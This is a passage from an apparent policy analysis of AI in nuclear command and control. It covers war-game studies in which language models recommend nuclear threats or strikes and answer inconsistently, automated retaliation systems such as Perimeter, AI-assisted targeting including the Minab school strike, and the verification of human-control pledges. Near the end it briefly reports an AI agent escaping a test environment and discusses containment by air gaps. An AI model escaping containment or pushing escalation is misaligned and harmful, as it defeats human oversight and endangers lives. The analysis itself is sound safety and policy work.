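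Jensen and colleagues tested eight models without the competition. They wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and asked each model to recommend an action from a fixed list. By changing which country the model advised and adding sentences about the danger, they made 9,514 versions of the questions. Each model answered every version five times, for a total of about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers. The models recommended nuclear threats much more often, in 8% to 22% of answers depending on the model.

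The models were also inconsistent. When a model was asked the same escalation question five times, all five answers agreed in only 43% of cases. In 24% of cases, it recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in some answers and something non-nuclear in others. Advice on using nuclear weapons should not change when a question is repeated word for word. The models also recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers when they advised North Korea, but in only 10% when they advised the United States. Some of that difference may reflect real strategy, because some countries do threaten early nuclear use.

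| Study | Players | Amount of play | Nuclear choices | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamparth and colleagues | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o | 80 simulated games for each set-up | Not available | 214 experts in 48 teams |
| Payne | Three models | 21 games, 329 turns | Tactical use in 95% of games | None |
| Jensen and colleagues | Eight models | About 380,000 answers | Use in under 2% of escalation answers; threats in 8–22% | None |

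The 95% and under 2% figures differ partly because the first counts games and the second counts answers. Payne's games averaged about 31 decisions, counting both sides. If each decision had an independent 2% chance of being nuclear use, about 47% of games that long would include it at least once. The rest of the gap probably comes from the rewards for escalation, the opponent's moves and the different mix of models, although both studies included GPT-5.2.

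### What war games can and cannot show

A war game cannot give the probability that a real government would use nuclear weapons. In these studies the researchers decided what counted as winning, what options existed and what the players knew. Human players also know that nobody will die, so the same doubt applies to games between people. Schwartz and Horowitz cite a series of war games played by military officers, officials and academics. In one scenario, between 11% and 21% of the groups that had a way to hack the enemy's nuclear command system launched a nuclear attack. Those figures are not comparable with Payne's because the games were so different, but they show that human players do not always refrain from using nuclear weapons either.

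The games also don't show what a president would do with a model's advice. In both 2026 studies the model chose an action and nobody reviewed it, while in a real command system its recommendation would pass through officers who could discard it. Jensen and colleagues suggest that researchers study people and models together and collect experts' answers to the same scenarios. Without such work, any estimate of the danger is not much better than a guess, because it has to combine a study of aircraft recognition with a study of models playing without people.

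War games are better at finding faults. One game can show that a model may move from restraint to a nuclear strike when the story changes, which is a defect in an adviser even if the story is unrealistic. The inconsistency that Jensen and colleagues found is more serious, because it is a defect under any theory of how crises work. An officer who asked a model once would not know whether it would give the opposite answer the next time. Asking several times and reporting every answer would show the officer how unstable the advice was, but not which answer was right. Gemini, the most consistent of the eight models on escalation, also recommended nuclear use most often.

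### Perimeter and orders without approval

As far as outsiders know, normal procedure in the nuclear-armed states requires approval before any launch order can go out. That approval need not come from the head of government, however. Schwartz and Horowitz note that American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan delegated authority to launch nuclear weapons in various circumstances. Delegation keeps a person in control, but that person may know much less than the president would.

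Perimeter, the Soviet system also known as Dead Hand, combined delegation with automation. As Schwartz and Horowitz describe it, someone first had to switch the system on. It then used radiation, earthquake and air-pressure sensors to detect nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked whether it could still communicate with the Soviet leadership. If it could not, it treated the leaders as dead and passed the authority to launch to a lower-ranking officer in a protected bunker. That officer could fire special command missiles, which would fly over the country and transmit launch orders to the surviving nuclear missiles.

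Perimeter automated the judgment that an attack had taken place and the transfer of authority, but apparently not the final decision to launch. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on the system, said that the leadership had considered a fully automatic version and rejected it. Popular accounts often describe Perimeter as fully automatic. Yarynich's account is better informed, but outsiders can't check it, and it doesn't establish how free the officer in the bunker would have been to refuse. An officer trained to carry out one procedure, who had received a signal from the system that the country's leaders were dead, might not have thought of carrying it out as a decision. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces said that Perimeter still existed and was on duty. It is not publicly known how far Russia has modernised it or whether it now contains AI.

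In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American specialists in nuclear deterrence, suggested that the United States might need its own "automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence". According to Schwartz and Horowitz, they reasoned that hypersonic weapons, stealthy nuclear cruise missiles and nuclear-armed underwater drones leave so little time to respond that a surprise attack might destroy the American command system before a president could order retaliation. The automated system was meant to ensure that retaliation would still follow.

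The proposal won little support. In September that year, Shanahan, who then ran the Pentagon's AI centre, said nuclear command was the one area where he would hesitate to use AI. Even analysts who see a use for AI in deterrence rejected the proposal. Jessica Cox and Heather Williams, whom Schwartz and Horowitz quote, think AI could improve nuclear warning and help find weaknesses in command systems, but that accountable people must always make the moral and ethical judgment to use the weapons.

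Critics of automated launch also point to failures of other automated systems. Schwartz and Horowitz mention the flight-control software behind the fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes and the 2010 "flash crash", in which trading programs wiped about a trillion dollars off the stock market within minutes. The market recovered, but nobody could undo a nuclear strike. An automated launch system would also attract hackers, who might try to trigger or disable it.

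Lowther and McGiffin were right that a country has a serious problem if its command system could be destroyed in minutes, but they turned to automation too quickly. The United States keeps missile submarines at sea that are hard for an enemy to find, and it could add more command posts, communication links and officials with authority to respond. Britain's sealed letters show that a government can arrange for retaliation after its own destruction without leaving the decision to a computer. An automated system would be worth considering only if all these measures failed, and even then the same attack might destroy its sensors.

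### Could guaranteed retaliation buy time?

A better argument for automated retaliation than speed is that, by making retaliation certain, it lets a leader wait to find out whether a warning is false. A leader who fears losing the ability to retaliate has a reason to launch as soon as the warning arrives. People who worked on Perimeter have said that allowing leaders to wait was one of its purposes. A Soviet leader who received an unclear warning could switch the system on and do nothing else. If the warning was false, there would be no explosions and the system would not launch any missiles.

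This argument is sound as far as it goes, so an automated system could in principle protect the time that human control requires. It is also harder to mistake something else for a nuclear explosion than for a missile's heat plume. A sensor network that reacts only to a combination of radiation, shock waves and a loss of contact would not have reacted to the sunlight that set off a false alarm in the Soviet satellite system in 1983. Perimeter could serve this purpose even though the Soviet Union kept it secret, because only Soviet leaders had to believe in it. Secrecy would have defeated the other purpose of such a system, which is to deter an enemy.

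The benefit depends on the leader trusting the system enough to wait, and on the system not mistaking an accidental explosion, or an attack by a third country, for an attack by the expected enemy. An explosion in the capital could trigger the sensors and cut contact with the leadership, whatever its cause. The officer in Perimeter's bunker might have caught such a mistake, but a fully automatic system would have no such officer. Hidden submarines offer a leader under pressure the same reassurance without these risks.

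A government could also use guaranteed retaliation to threaten others. Schwartz and Horowitz tested this in three experiments in Britain, two on members of the public (800 people in one and about 1,060 in the other) and one on 117 members of Parliament. In the scenario, Russia invaded Estonia in 2030 and threatened to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO responded with missiles or strike aircraft. In one version Vladimir Putin would make the final decision, and in the other a computer would launch automatically.

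In the first experiment, people thought nuclear use was about 12 percentage points more likely under the automated threat. Under that threat, 20% strongly opposed defying Russia, compared with 11% when the threat was not automated. Results were less consistent across the three experiments, and the first had used the starkest wording. Members of the public thought automation made an accidental launch more likely, but the politicians did not.

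Participants in the experiments were told that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was switched on. A real government would find that hard to prove, because it could claim to have given up control while keeping a hidden off switch. The results still suggest that a reckless government could gain something by giving up human control. A leader in a confrontation might want to look unable to back down, as a driver in a game of chicken might throw away the steering wheel. A pledge to keep humans in control would hinder that tactic, so other countries have a practical reason to want one.

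### When the human is the danger

Some people object that relying on human control puts too much faith in the person who decides. A president can be drunk, furious, ill or wrong, and in the United States nobody else has the legal power to stop a valid order. Requiring human approval would offer no protection in that case, because the president starting the war would also be the person whose approval was needed.

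Two cases from the 1970s show how little the American system provides for questioning a president's order to launch nuclear weapons. In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major training to launch missiles, asked how he could know that an order came from a sane president. The Air Force took him off the course and later discharged him. The next year, according to his own later account, Defence Secretary James Schlesinger told commanders to check any unusual orders from President Richard Nixon with him first. Schlesinger had no legal authority to block such an order, so his instruction could have worked only if officers chose to break the chain of command.

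The objection shows that human control is not enough, but it doesn't show that machines would do better. A leader would still decide when to switch on an automated launch system and what should trigger it, so a rash leader would remain dangerous. The system could also launch weapons when no leader wanted it to. Shanahan concedes that people "are and will forever remain highly fallible" and expects AI to match or exceed them at more and more military tasks, but he argues that we should not automatically conclude that AI is the answer.

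AI could be a useful check on a fallible leader. Some participants in the Federation of American Scientists' workshop thought it might offset human bias by presenting the facts in a more balanced way. A program that lists the reasons why a warning may be false would be fairly safe if officers had time to read the list, because they could check each reason and a poor list would do little harm.

Workshop participants also heard a bolder idea, that an AI agent might take control and prevent a launch. This is the opposite of the usual fear, that AI will cause one, and it has some appeal for people who trust a program more than a president with the decision. But a program with a veto would be an obvious target, since an enemy who corrupted it could stop the country from launching its nuclear weapons. The veto would also break the promise of human control, even though it could never start a war.

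A second person could provide much of the same protection. Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu have repeatedly introduced a bill that would forbid a president to use nuclear weapons first without a declaration of war by Congress. Opponents worry that such limits would weaken the threat to defend allies with nuclear weapons, and that a vote would take too long. The concern about time is weaker for first use than for retaliation, because no missiles are on their way. For retaliation, a government could require one other official to agree, with successors in case that official is dead. The second official would add much less protection if both people read the same AI-written summary, because whatever misled one would probably mislead the other.

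## Targeting and conventional systems at the edge of the commitments

Software can make nuclear war more likely without playing any part in the launch decision. It can help write the plans a president chooses from, find another country's hidden missiles, or pick conventional targets that turn out to matter for nuclear command. Whether resolution 80/23 and the national pledges cover these uses depends largely on what counts as part of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), and governments have not agreed on that.

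US doctrine defines NC3 broadly. As Shanahan summarises it, NC3 supports planning and "situation monitoring" as well as launch orders, and this monitoring covers information on "forces and possible targets". The Federation of American Scientists says the network includes more than 200 separate acquisition programmes. Even so, a lot of software that could affect a nuclear decision is outside it.

### Drawing up the strike plans

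Nuclear planners choose targets, decide how sure they want to be of destroying each one, and assign weapons to them. They also calculate each weapon's speed and the height at which it should explode. Computers have helped with these calculations since the Cold War. AI could also suggest targets, predict how an enemy would react, and compare far more combinations of weapons and targets than human planners could. There is little public evidence that any country uses it for these tasks. In his July 2026 speech, published by the Arms Control Association, Kimball said AI was entering NC3 but only "possibly" nuclear targeting.

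Some of the most important choices in a plan can look like technical settings. Suppose that each warhead has a 70% chance of destroying its target. Two warheads that fail independently would have a 91% chance, and three would have a 97% chance. If planners require at least a 90% chance of destroying each of 100 targets, they need 200 warheads. If they require 95%, they need 300. A president who sees only the finished plan may never learn that raising the requirement by five percentage points added 100 nuclear explosions.

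A program can also narrow the president's options long before a crisis. If it ranks 40 possible plans and the staff work out only the top three in detail, the other 37 will not be ready when the president needs them. One of those might have been a much smaller strike, or one that avoided flying missiles over a third country. The president would still choose freely among the prepared plans, but nobody with political authority would have shaped that list.

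People have done this without AI. The first unified American war plan, which took effect in 1961, gave the president little choice beyond an all-out attack on the Soviet Union, China and their allies. AI could even widen the choice by letting staff prepare and update a larger number of limited options. Participants in the Federation's workshop thought that AI for planning would need a lot of data, based on fact rather than theory. Such data exist for terrain and flight paths, but not for how a nuclear-armed government would respond to a limited nuclear strike, because none has ever suffered one. Using AI to calculate routes is therefore easier to defend than using it to rank options by the enemy's likely response.

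The 2024 affirmation by China and the United States concerns only the decision to use nuclear weapons, so it does not cover planning. Paragraph 1 of the resolution probably does cover planning, at least for the United States, whose doctrine makes it part of nuclear command. The French, British and American promise to control actions "critical to informing" nuclear decisions also applies to planning, because the planned options are a large part of what a leader learns in a crisis. An officer's signature on the finished plan could satisfy that promise, but it would mean more if the officer had also looked at the options that the program ranked low.

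### Finding mobile missiles and submarines

Several countries rely on truck-mounted missiles and submarines to be able to retaliate after an attack. These forces are safe only while an enemy doesn't know where they are. AI that combined satellite images, radar and underwater sound could help find them, and Shanahan considers this use especially destabilising.

Small improvements in tracking can greatly raise an attacker's chance of destroying all of a country's mobile launchers. Suppose a country has 50 launchers, and an attacker has a 90% chance of finding and destroying each one. On average five would survive, and the chance of none surviving would be about 0.5%. If the attacker's chance against each launcher rose to 99%, the chance of none surviving would be about 61%. These figures assume that the attacker's failures are independent, but a program that could not detect launchers under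 one kind of camouflage might miss many at once. The attacker would therefore be unwise to trust the 61%. But the threatened government doesn't know how good the program is, and may assume the worst.

A government that expects to lose its missiles has reason to disperse them early, to let field commanders launch them, or to fire first. Its leader could have accurate information, enough time and full power to refuse, and still decide to launch, so human control over that decision does not remove the danger. A pledge by the country tracking the missiles does not address it either, because the pledge covers only that country's own nuclear decisions.

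The commitments fit this use badly. An American tracking program could count as "situation monitoring" and so fall under paragraph 1, but a navy could reasonably call its submarine-hunting software conventional. The allies' formula would apply if the tracking informed a decision about using nuclear weapons, but not if the plan was to destroy the launchers with conventional missiles, even though the state that owns the launchers would have just as much to fear.

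It is hard to tell how close AI is to this kind of tracking. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published by Bloomberg in 2024, showing that the American targeting system Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and less than 30% of the time in conditions such as bad weather. One interviewee in its report on Ukrainian drones said automatic targeting catches fewer than half of targets because the rest are camouflaged. The Pentagon's figures are old for such a fast-moving technology, and neither source covers the tracking of nuclear forces. Submarines are harder to find than trucks, but some countries have very few at sea for an enemy to find. Britain usually has only one armed submarine on patrol.

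Tracking can also calm a crisis. Shanahan lists more consistent detection of an adversary's forces among AI's possible benefits, and a government that can see the other side's launchers still in their garages has less reason to fear a surprise attack. But it could also use the same images to target those launchers.

### Conventional software beside nuclear forces

Battle-management software merges data from many sensors, shows commanders where forces are, and helps them assign weapons. Some of the satellites, radars, communication links and staff that conventional forces rely on also serve nuclear forces. Specialists call this overlap entanglement, and it creates two dangers.

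A conventional strike could destroy equipment that the enemy also uses for nuclear warning or command. The enemy might mistake the strike for the start of a nuclear attack, and would have fewer sensors to check with. In May 2024 Ukrainian drones damaged a Russian early-warning radar near Armavir, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. But Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Russia had no reason to think that a Ukrainian nuclear attack would follow. Russia would have much more reason to fear one after an American strike on the same radar.

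Fast target selection makes such a strike more likely. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports that Maven's users can ask for lists of radar stations, communications nodes or senior commanders, ranked by strategic importance. In a war with a nuclear-armed state, the top-ranked communications node might carry nuclear orders. By the White House's count, the United States hit more than 2,000 command-and-control targets and 1,500 air-defence targets in the first 38 days of its 2026 war with Iran. Iran has no nuclear weapons, but lists of that length for Russia or China would almost certainly include equipment with a nuclear role.

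The other danger is that conclusions from conventional systems reach nuclear staffs. Shanahan cites Maven's image recognition as a seemingly unrelated program that could compound other errors shaping a nuclear decision. Participants in the Federation's workshop feared that, as AI became routine, staff would use its output in ways its designers had not intended. In October 2024 the commander of US nuclear forces spoke of AI's potential for "more effective integration of conventional and nuclear capabilities", according to the Arms Control Association. Such integration could give a president a better alternative to nuclear weapons, but it would also make it harder to say which software counts as nuclear.

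The table applies the commitments to all three uses. The verdicts are inferences from the wording, and no government has published its own.

| Use | Resolution, paragraph 1 | China–US affirmation, 2024 | Allies' formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear planning | Probably covered | Not covered | Covered if the options are "critical" |
| Tracking mobile forces | Covered only if the tracker counts as NC3 | Not covered | Covered if it informs a nuclear decision |
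| Conventional battle management | Only equipment shared with NC3 | Not covered | Only data that inform a nuclear decision |

The understanding between Trump and Xi that Bessent described in November 2026 extends to conventional operations, but its only condition is that people be "involved".

### Maven in the war on Iran

The American air campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, gives some idea of what involvement can mean in practice. It is a conventional case, and there is no public evidence that Maven had a nuclear role in it.

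Maven, made by the company Palantir, began in 2017 as a way to sort through drone footage. Klare writes that it now combines radar signals, satellite and drone images and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield. It also suggests which unit should strike a target, from what direction and with which munitions, and commanders can go from target to strike plan by clicking on a screen. From late 2024 it used Anthropic's language model Claude to help produce and rank target lists. The Pentagon has since barred Anthropic because the company refused to work on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance.

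*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war. That averages about one every minute and a half, but it doesn't show how long anyone spent on each target, since many people worked at once and planners may have chosen many of the targets before the war. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" amount of time to review the intelligence, which makes meaningful human control increasingly difficult.

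Louis Mosley, who runs Palantir in Britain and Europe, disagreed in a BBC interview that MyJoyOnline republished. He called Maven a support tool and said that "there's always a human in the loop" who makes the final decision. Asked whether commanders short of time might order their officers to rubber-stamp its output, he said that was a question for the military. His answer is fair about legal responsibility, but it leaves open whether the person in the loop can do the job. The Pentagon has made Maven a long-term programme for all the armed forces, so more staffs will probably come to depend on it.

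### The strike on the school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), which tracks civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead, most of them children. Other counts range from 156 to more than 170. A UN fact-finding mission attributed the strike to two American cruise missiles, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The school shared a block with buildings of Iran's Revolutionary Guards navy and stood on land that was once part of the Guards' base, The New York Times (2026) reported. These facts are well established, but as of September the US military had not officially acknowledged responsibility, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026).

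The best-supported explanation is that the Americans used old data. Just Security, a law and policy journal, summarises press reports that a preliminary military inquiry blamed outdated target coding by the Defense Intelligence Agency. According to Washington Post reporting carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), officials believed the building was an arms depot, and one person familiar with the strike recalled confusion about why it was on the target list. These accounts rest on anonymous sources. O'Connor notes that the Pentagon had not released its findings by late November.

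AI's role in the attack is disputed. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to be the cause and spoke of human error. Later leaks suggested that the software played a larger role. EconoTimes relays a Bloomberg investigation whose sources took part in the internal review. They said military records still labelled the school as a Revolutionary Guards site, Maven recommended it for attack on the first day, and some staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Bloomberg also reported that the military's civilian-harm specialists never assessed the site, and linked this partly to staff cuts. It did not report that Maven ordered or carried out the attack. David Petraeus, a retired general, has said he believes a human made the final decision.

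CNN's sources put more of the blame on people. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), they said that officials ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, for the sake of "expediency". The warnings were built into the Pentagon's platform for developing targets, so if this account is right, the software did flag the problem.

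These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because people can fail to update a database and software can then turn the old entry into a recommended target faster than anyone checks it. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* relays such an explanation, blaming old data and a rushed, software-supported process rather than a language model. Nobody outside the inquiry can tell whether a slower process would have caught the mistake, and it might not have. In 1999, with no AI involved, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, and the United States blamed outdated maps and databases. Maven most plausibly contributed at Minab by producing so many targets so quickly that people were tempted to skip a check, but the public evidence doesn't prove this.

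Human approval would not excuse the strike. Human Rights Watch (2026) argued that it was no "blameless mistake", because the military had a duty to take all feasible precautions, and the UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that it was a war crime. If a person did approve the strike based on the old entry, the strike that killed the children would still have been consistent with a promise of human involvement.

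The comparison with nuclear weapons has limits. Nuclear planners have months to examine each target, and probably do so more carefully. But their plans may sit unused for years while buildings change hands, and a president with ten minutes can't recheck the entries. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results afterwards. Checking after a nuclear strike would be far too late, so the plan has to be checked before it is used.

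Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and, according to The Yeshiva World, expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. That could help if the program compares each entry with recent satellite images, but checking entries against the same database would only confirm the error.

### A narrow or a broad commitment

A narrow commitment would require only that a person make any decision to use nuclear weapons. Its great advantage is that governments will accept it, since four of the five nuclear-weapon States have already promised something close to it. It is also fairly clear. Shanahan thinks the danger of automated launch authority is well understood and relatively easy to prohibit. Because the rule covers so little, any breach would be too serious for a government to dismiss as a technicality.

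The drawback is that it forbids something almost no government says it wants and permits all three of the uses described above. Leaders may also come to believe, because of it, that they have dealt with the problem. The false alarms of the Cold War came from bad information rather than from machines with launch authority, which suggests that bad information is still the more likely cause of disaster.

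A broad commitment would cover the systems that produce that information. Shanahan wants governments to examine every conventional sensor, network and decision tool that could influence a nuclear decision. This is sensible as a programme of internal study, but an international promise of the same scope would cover thousands of ordinary programs, many of them secret. Few nuclear-armed states would agree. According to the Arms Control Association, the United States objected even to the General Assembly's wider resolution on military AI, saying it risked "creating a global governance regime". Governments would also constantly break such a broad promise in small ways, and they might start to treat the rule about launch just as casually.

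Human control would remedy only some of the problems a broad commitment would cover, though supporters of such a commitment also tend to assume it would remedy them all. It would help with planning, where a person can question the target data and the rejected options, but it would do little about tracking, because an officer's approval of a report on a launcher's location doesn't make the launcher any safer.

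It is probably better to keep the launch rule short and add separate, specific rules for related systems. Armed forces could, for example, mark suspected nuclear warning and command sites in their conventional target databases and require a senior commander's approval to strike them. A government could do this alone and without revealing anything, but the marks would be only as reliable as the database, which was the weak point at Minab.

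Rivals can sometimes go further. Under an agreement signed in 1988, India and Pakistan promise not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and they exchange lists of these every January. But the lists cover reactors and similar plants, and neither government would want to disclose the locations of its command bunkers. Restraint in tracking submarines would be even harder to agree on, because navies have spent decades learning to find them and would be reluctant to stop.

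## Whether a pledge of human control can be verified

Other governments cannot currently check whether a nuclear-armed state keeps a promise of human control. Inspectors could in principle confirm a few physical facts, such as the absence of a cable connecting a computer running AI to a launch console. But they have no known way to tell whether the officers at the console judge the evidence for themselves or simply approve what the computer proposes. A state's own legislators and safety reviewers are better placed to find out, but rivals have little reason to trust their findings.

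Verification means gathering evidence that lets one party judge whether another is keeping a commitment. It differs from transparency, which means releasing information whether or not anyone can check it, and from confidence-building. If a government announces that it has 400 missiles, it is being transparent, and a rival that counts the silos in satellite images is verifying the announcement. Giving a day's notice before test-firing a missile is an example of confidence-building.

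Most proposals on AI in nuclear command would provide transparency or build confidence, and very few would verify anything. Participants in the Strategic Foresight Group's *Roundtable on AI-NC3 Interface* considered transparency ideal but difficult, because meaningful transparency would need robust verification, which did not look practical in the short term.

### How inspectors check missiles

Nuclear verification began with objects too large to hide. Under their 1972 agreements, the United States and the Soviet Union used satellites to count each other's missile silos and submarines, and promised not to interfere with each other's satellites. Inspectors under the NPT work on the ground. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) explains that states declare how much nuclear material they have and where it is. Inspectors then measure the material, keep it under surveillance and check that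 each plant's layout matches the declaration.

Some treaties needed more inventive verification methods. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) cites the 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet ground-launched intermediate-range missiles. In its launch canister, the banned SS-20 looked much like the permitted SS-25. But the SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 only one, so American inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons that came through the canister.

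New START allowed up to 18 inspections a year in each country. Inspectors chose a missile, and the host opened its nose and covered the warheads so that the inspectors could count them without seeing their shape. The treaty has expired, but Kimball argues in his speech for the Arms Control Association that countries could still verify a freeze on launchers from a distance. By his figures, Russia and the United States each have fewer than 800 strategic launchers, and China has about 550, including empty silos.

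These methods work because each missile takes years to build and can be in only one place at a time, and because missiles matter mainly in large numbers. New START allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads. A country that hid ten more would have gained very little, and hiding hundreds would have been hard.

### Why software is harder to check

A satellite can't photograph a program. Even if an inspector spent a month examining a missile-warning program, the host could load a different version an hour after she left, or run one at another site all along. A violation could also be much smaller than under a missile treaty, because changing one program at one command post might be enough to break the pledge.

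Machine learning also makes verification harder. Inspectors can measure a missile against an objective standard, but they cannot reliably tell what a trained network will do by examining its contents. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* finds that the methods for interpreting such networks are not yet mature enough to produce evidence that experts everywhere would accept.

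The software is also among a state's most closely guarded secrets, because an enemy who understood it could deceive it. Even simple figures are sensitive. If inspectors established that officers take six minutes to assess an alarm, the state would have shown that its officers are careful, but an attacker would also know to plan a strike that leaves them only five minutes.

Inspectors could not verify a pledge of human control by examining software alone, even if a state showed them everything, because the pledge is partly about how people use the software.

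### Two command posts

Two hypothetical command posts have identical consoles and software, and the same rule that two officers must examine the evidence before they confirm a missile warning. Officers at the careful post compare the satellite and radar readings and sometimes reject the program's conclusion, while those at the careless post confirm whatever the screen shows. An inspector visits one of the posts without knowing which, and initially considers either equally likely.

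Both posts have the rule book and a "confirm" button that only a person can press, so seeing them gives her no reason to change her mind. Evidence helps her only if it is more likely at one post than at the other. If it is nine times as likely at the careful post, her odds of being there go from 1:1 to 9:1, which raises her confidence from 50% to 90%.

The figures in the table are invented. Each row starts again from 50%.

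| What the inspector finds | Chance at the careful post | Chance at the careless post | Her confidence that the post is careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| A button only a person can press | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| A rule that officers must examine the data | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Training on how the software fails | 80% | 40% | 67% |
| Officers usually take over two minutes in exercises | 90% | 30% | 75% |
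| Officers reject a false alarm in a surprise exercise | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| The same, but the officers knew it was coming | 90% | 90% | 50% |

Training records are weak evidence because officers can sit through a course and forget it. Decision times can show that officers were careless, but they are weaker evidence that officers were careful. Officers who confirm within five seconds can't have checked the radar, but officers who take three minutes may have spent two of them waiting.

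The rate at which officers reject the software's warnings can mislead an inspector. Careful officers using good software may have no reason to reject a warning for a year, while careless ones may reject three in every hundred because a manager set that target. The rate is informative only if someone has planted false alarms among the warnings. The exercise must also include simulated attacks, because officers who reject every warning aren't examining the data either.

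Combining all the rows would not justify near-certainty, because a government that stages one piece of evidence will probably stage the others too. If there is an even chance that the host secretly warns careless officers before every surprise exercise, so that they do as well as careful ones, one correct refusal raises the inspector's confidence only to 64%, and no number of further successes can raise it above 67%. A failure is still informative, because a government is unlikely to stage one. If the officers confirm the planted alarm, her confidence falls to 17%.

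An inspector would therefore want surprise exercises and accurate timings, which are exactly what an attacker would want too.

### Doctrines and talks between experts

Publishing a doctrine, as resolution 80/23 urges, reveals almost no sensitive information, but it also proves almost nothing, because a government could publish the same text whether its command posts were careful or careless. Officials and journalists could still compare the doctrine with later conduct, especially if it names tasks that AI may not perform. A budget request or a contractor's advertisement might then contradict it. American breaches would be easier to detect this way than Chinese ones, however, because the United States publishes far more.

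All five nuclear-weapon States have now made some statement on human control of nuclear weapons. Russia, long counted as the only one without such a statement, told the NPT Review Conference in May 2026 that "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role" in its nuclear affairs, according to the Arms Control Association. In its own report for the conference, the United States repeated its promise to keep a human "in the loop", so that promise no longer rests only on the Biden administration's text.

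Talks between experts could clarify what such phrases mean. The five states have sponsored an official dialogue among experts and young scholars since 2009, but the Future of Life Institute (2025) noted that the dialogue did not cover AI and nuclear weapons together. The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026) calls on the five to develop a common agenda on human control, communication after incidents, and how warning systems should treat AI-generated assessments. Kimball proposes that all nuclear-armed states give a standing group of governmental experts regular reports on the AI tools in their command systems and on their safeguards.

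Talks can produce some evidence about compliance if delegations are asked the right questions, but they would not prove it, because delegates can lie and may not know what happens in their own command posts. If a delegation cannot explain what its officers do when satellite and radar warnings disagree, perhaps nobody has decided. Each government controls what its delegates reveal, so the risk of exposing secrets is small.

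Politics may be a bigger obstacle to verification than secrecy. In its explanation of vote in October 2025, the United States said it shared the goal of strengthening disarmament verification but opposed a UN group of scientific and technical experts on the subject because of the cost. It could raise the same objection to a group on AI.

Hotlines would also build confidence without verifying anything, because a leader who called about a suspicious movement would still have to decide whether to believe the answer. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) suggest dedicated hotlines for incidents involving AI in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, and think they could be particularly relevant for India and Pakistan.

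### Exercises and shared tests

Foreign observers at an exercise could see how officers deal with a false alarm, which no document can show. But the host would choose the date, the crew and probably the scenario, so it could rehearse the exercise. The observers would also learn how the post works.

Rivals have once accepted something close to this. Around New Year 2000, Russian officers sat with American ones at a base in Colorado to watch missile-warning data together, in case the date change caused computer errors. The Americans shared processed warnings but not the software that produced them. The two countries then agreed to build a permanent centre in Moscow, but never opened it.

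A European Leadership Network commentary proposes a more modest model, the Vienna Document, under which European and North American states exchange military information and give notice of large conventional exercises. A version for AI could begin with notice of exercises that involve autonomous systems. Such notice would make a sudden movement of forces less alarming, though it would not show who was in control of them. The commentary advises against using the European security body behind the Vienna Document to seek details of sensitive nuclear systems.

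A compromise would be a joint exercise in a mock command post with invented software. It would expose very little and could show that officers from both countries know how to question a program's output, but not that they do so in their own command posts.

Shared test standards would cover the software as well as the crews. Su and colleagues suggest that states that already cooperate on nuclear matters develop common frameworks for assessing AI risks. They compare this to past cooperation on permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone from arming a weapon without the right code. In the 1960s American officials discussed these locks publicly, partly so that the Soviet Union would adopt them, because safer Soviet weapons also made Americans safer.

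A shared standard does not prove that anyone meets it. A state could train its program on the test cases, or test one program and install another. But a state that uses the standard to find its own mistakes has little reason to do either, which makes a standard one of the more promising proposals. The United States may first have to write its own. The Federation of American Scientists reported in 2025 that there was no known American guidance for judging where AI belongs in NC3.

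### A physical break between AI and launch systems

Kimball wants AI that assists with warning to remain physically disconnected from launch authority. The Federation's workshop considered a similar "air gap" to stop AI agents from spreading into other systems. After an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment in 2026, the European Leadership Network concluded that assurances about how a model will behave are not enough, and that several layers of barriers should keep AI tools away from data and functions outside their role.

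Inspectors could check a physical break between the warning computer and the launch system better than almost anything about the software. They can trace cables, seal unused sockets and return later to check that the seals are intact. They could establish with fair confidence that the warning computer at the site they visited had no way to send a launch order on the day of the visit.

Inspectors would also learn the location of the post and the layout of its network, which few governments would allow. A host could hide a radio link, reconnect the cable during a crisis or use a different setup at another site. Malicious software can also reach computers that have no network connection. Stuxnet, the program that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably reached their control systems on a USB stick.

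A careless command post could pass an inspection that checks only for a physical break between the computer that makes a recommendation and the console where an officer enters it. The officer could copy the recommendation from one to the other without thinking, just as a cable would transmit it. The break therefore supports the narrow promise that no machine will launch a nuclear weapon by itself, but it does not show that a person has judged the warning.

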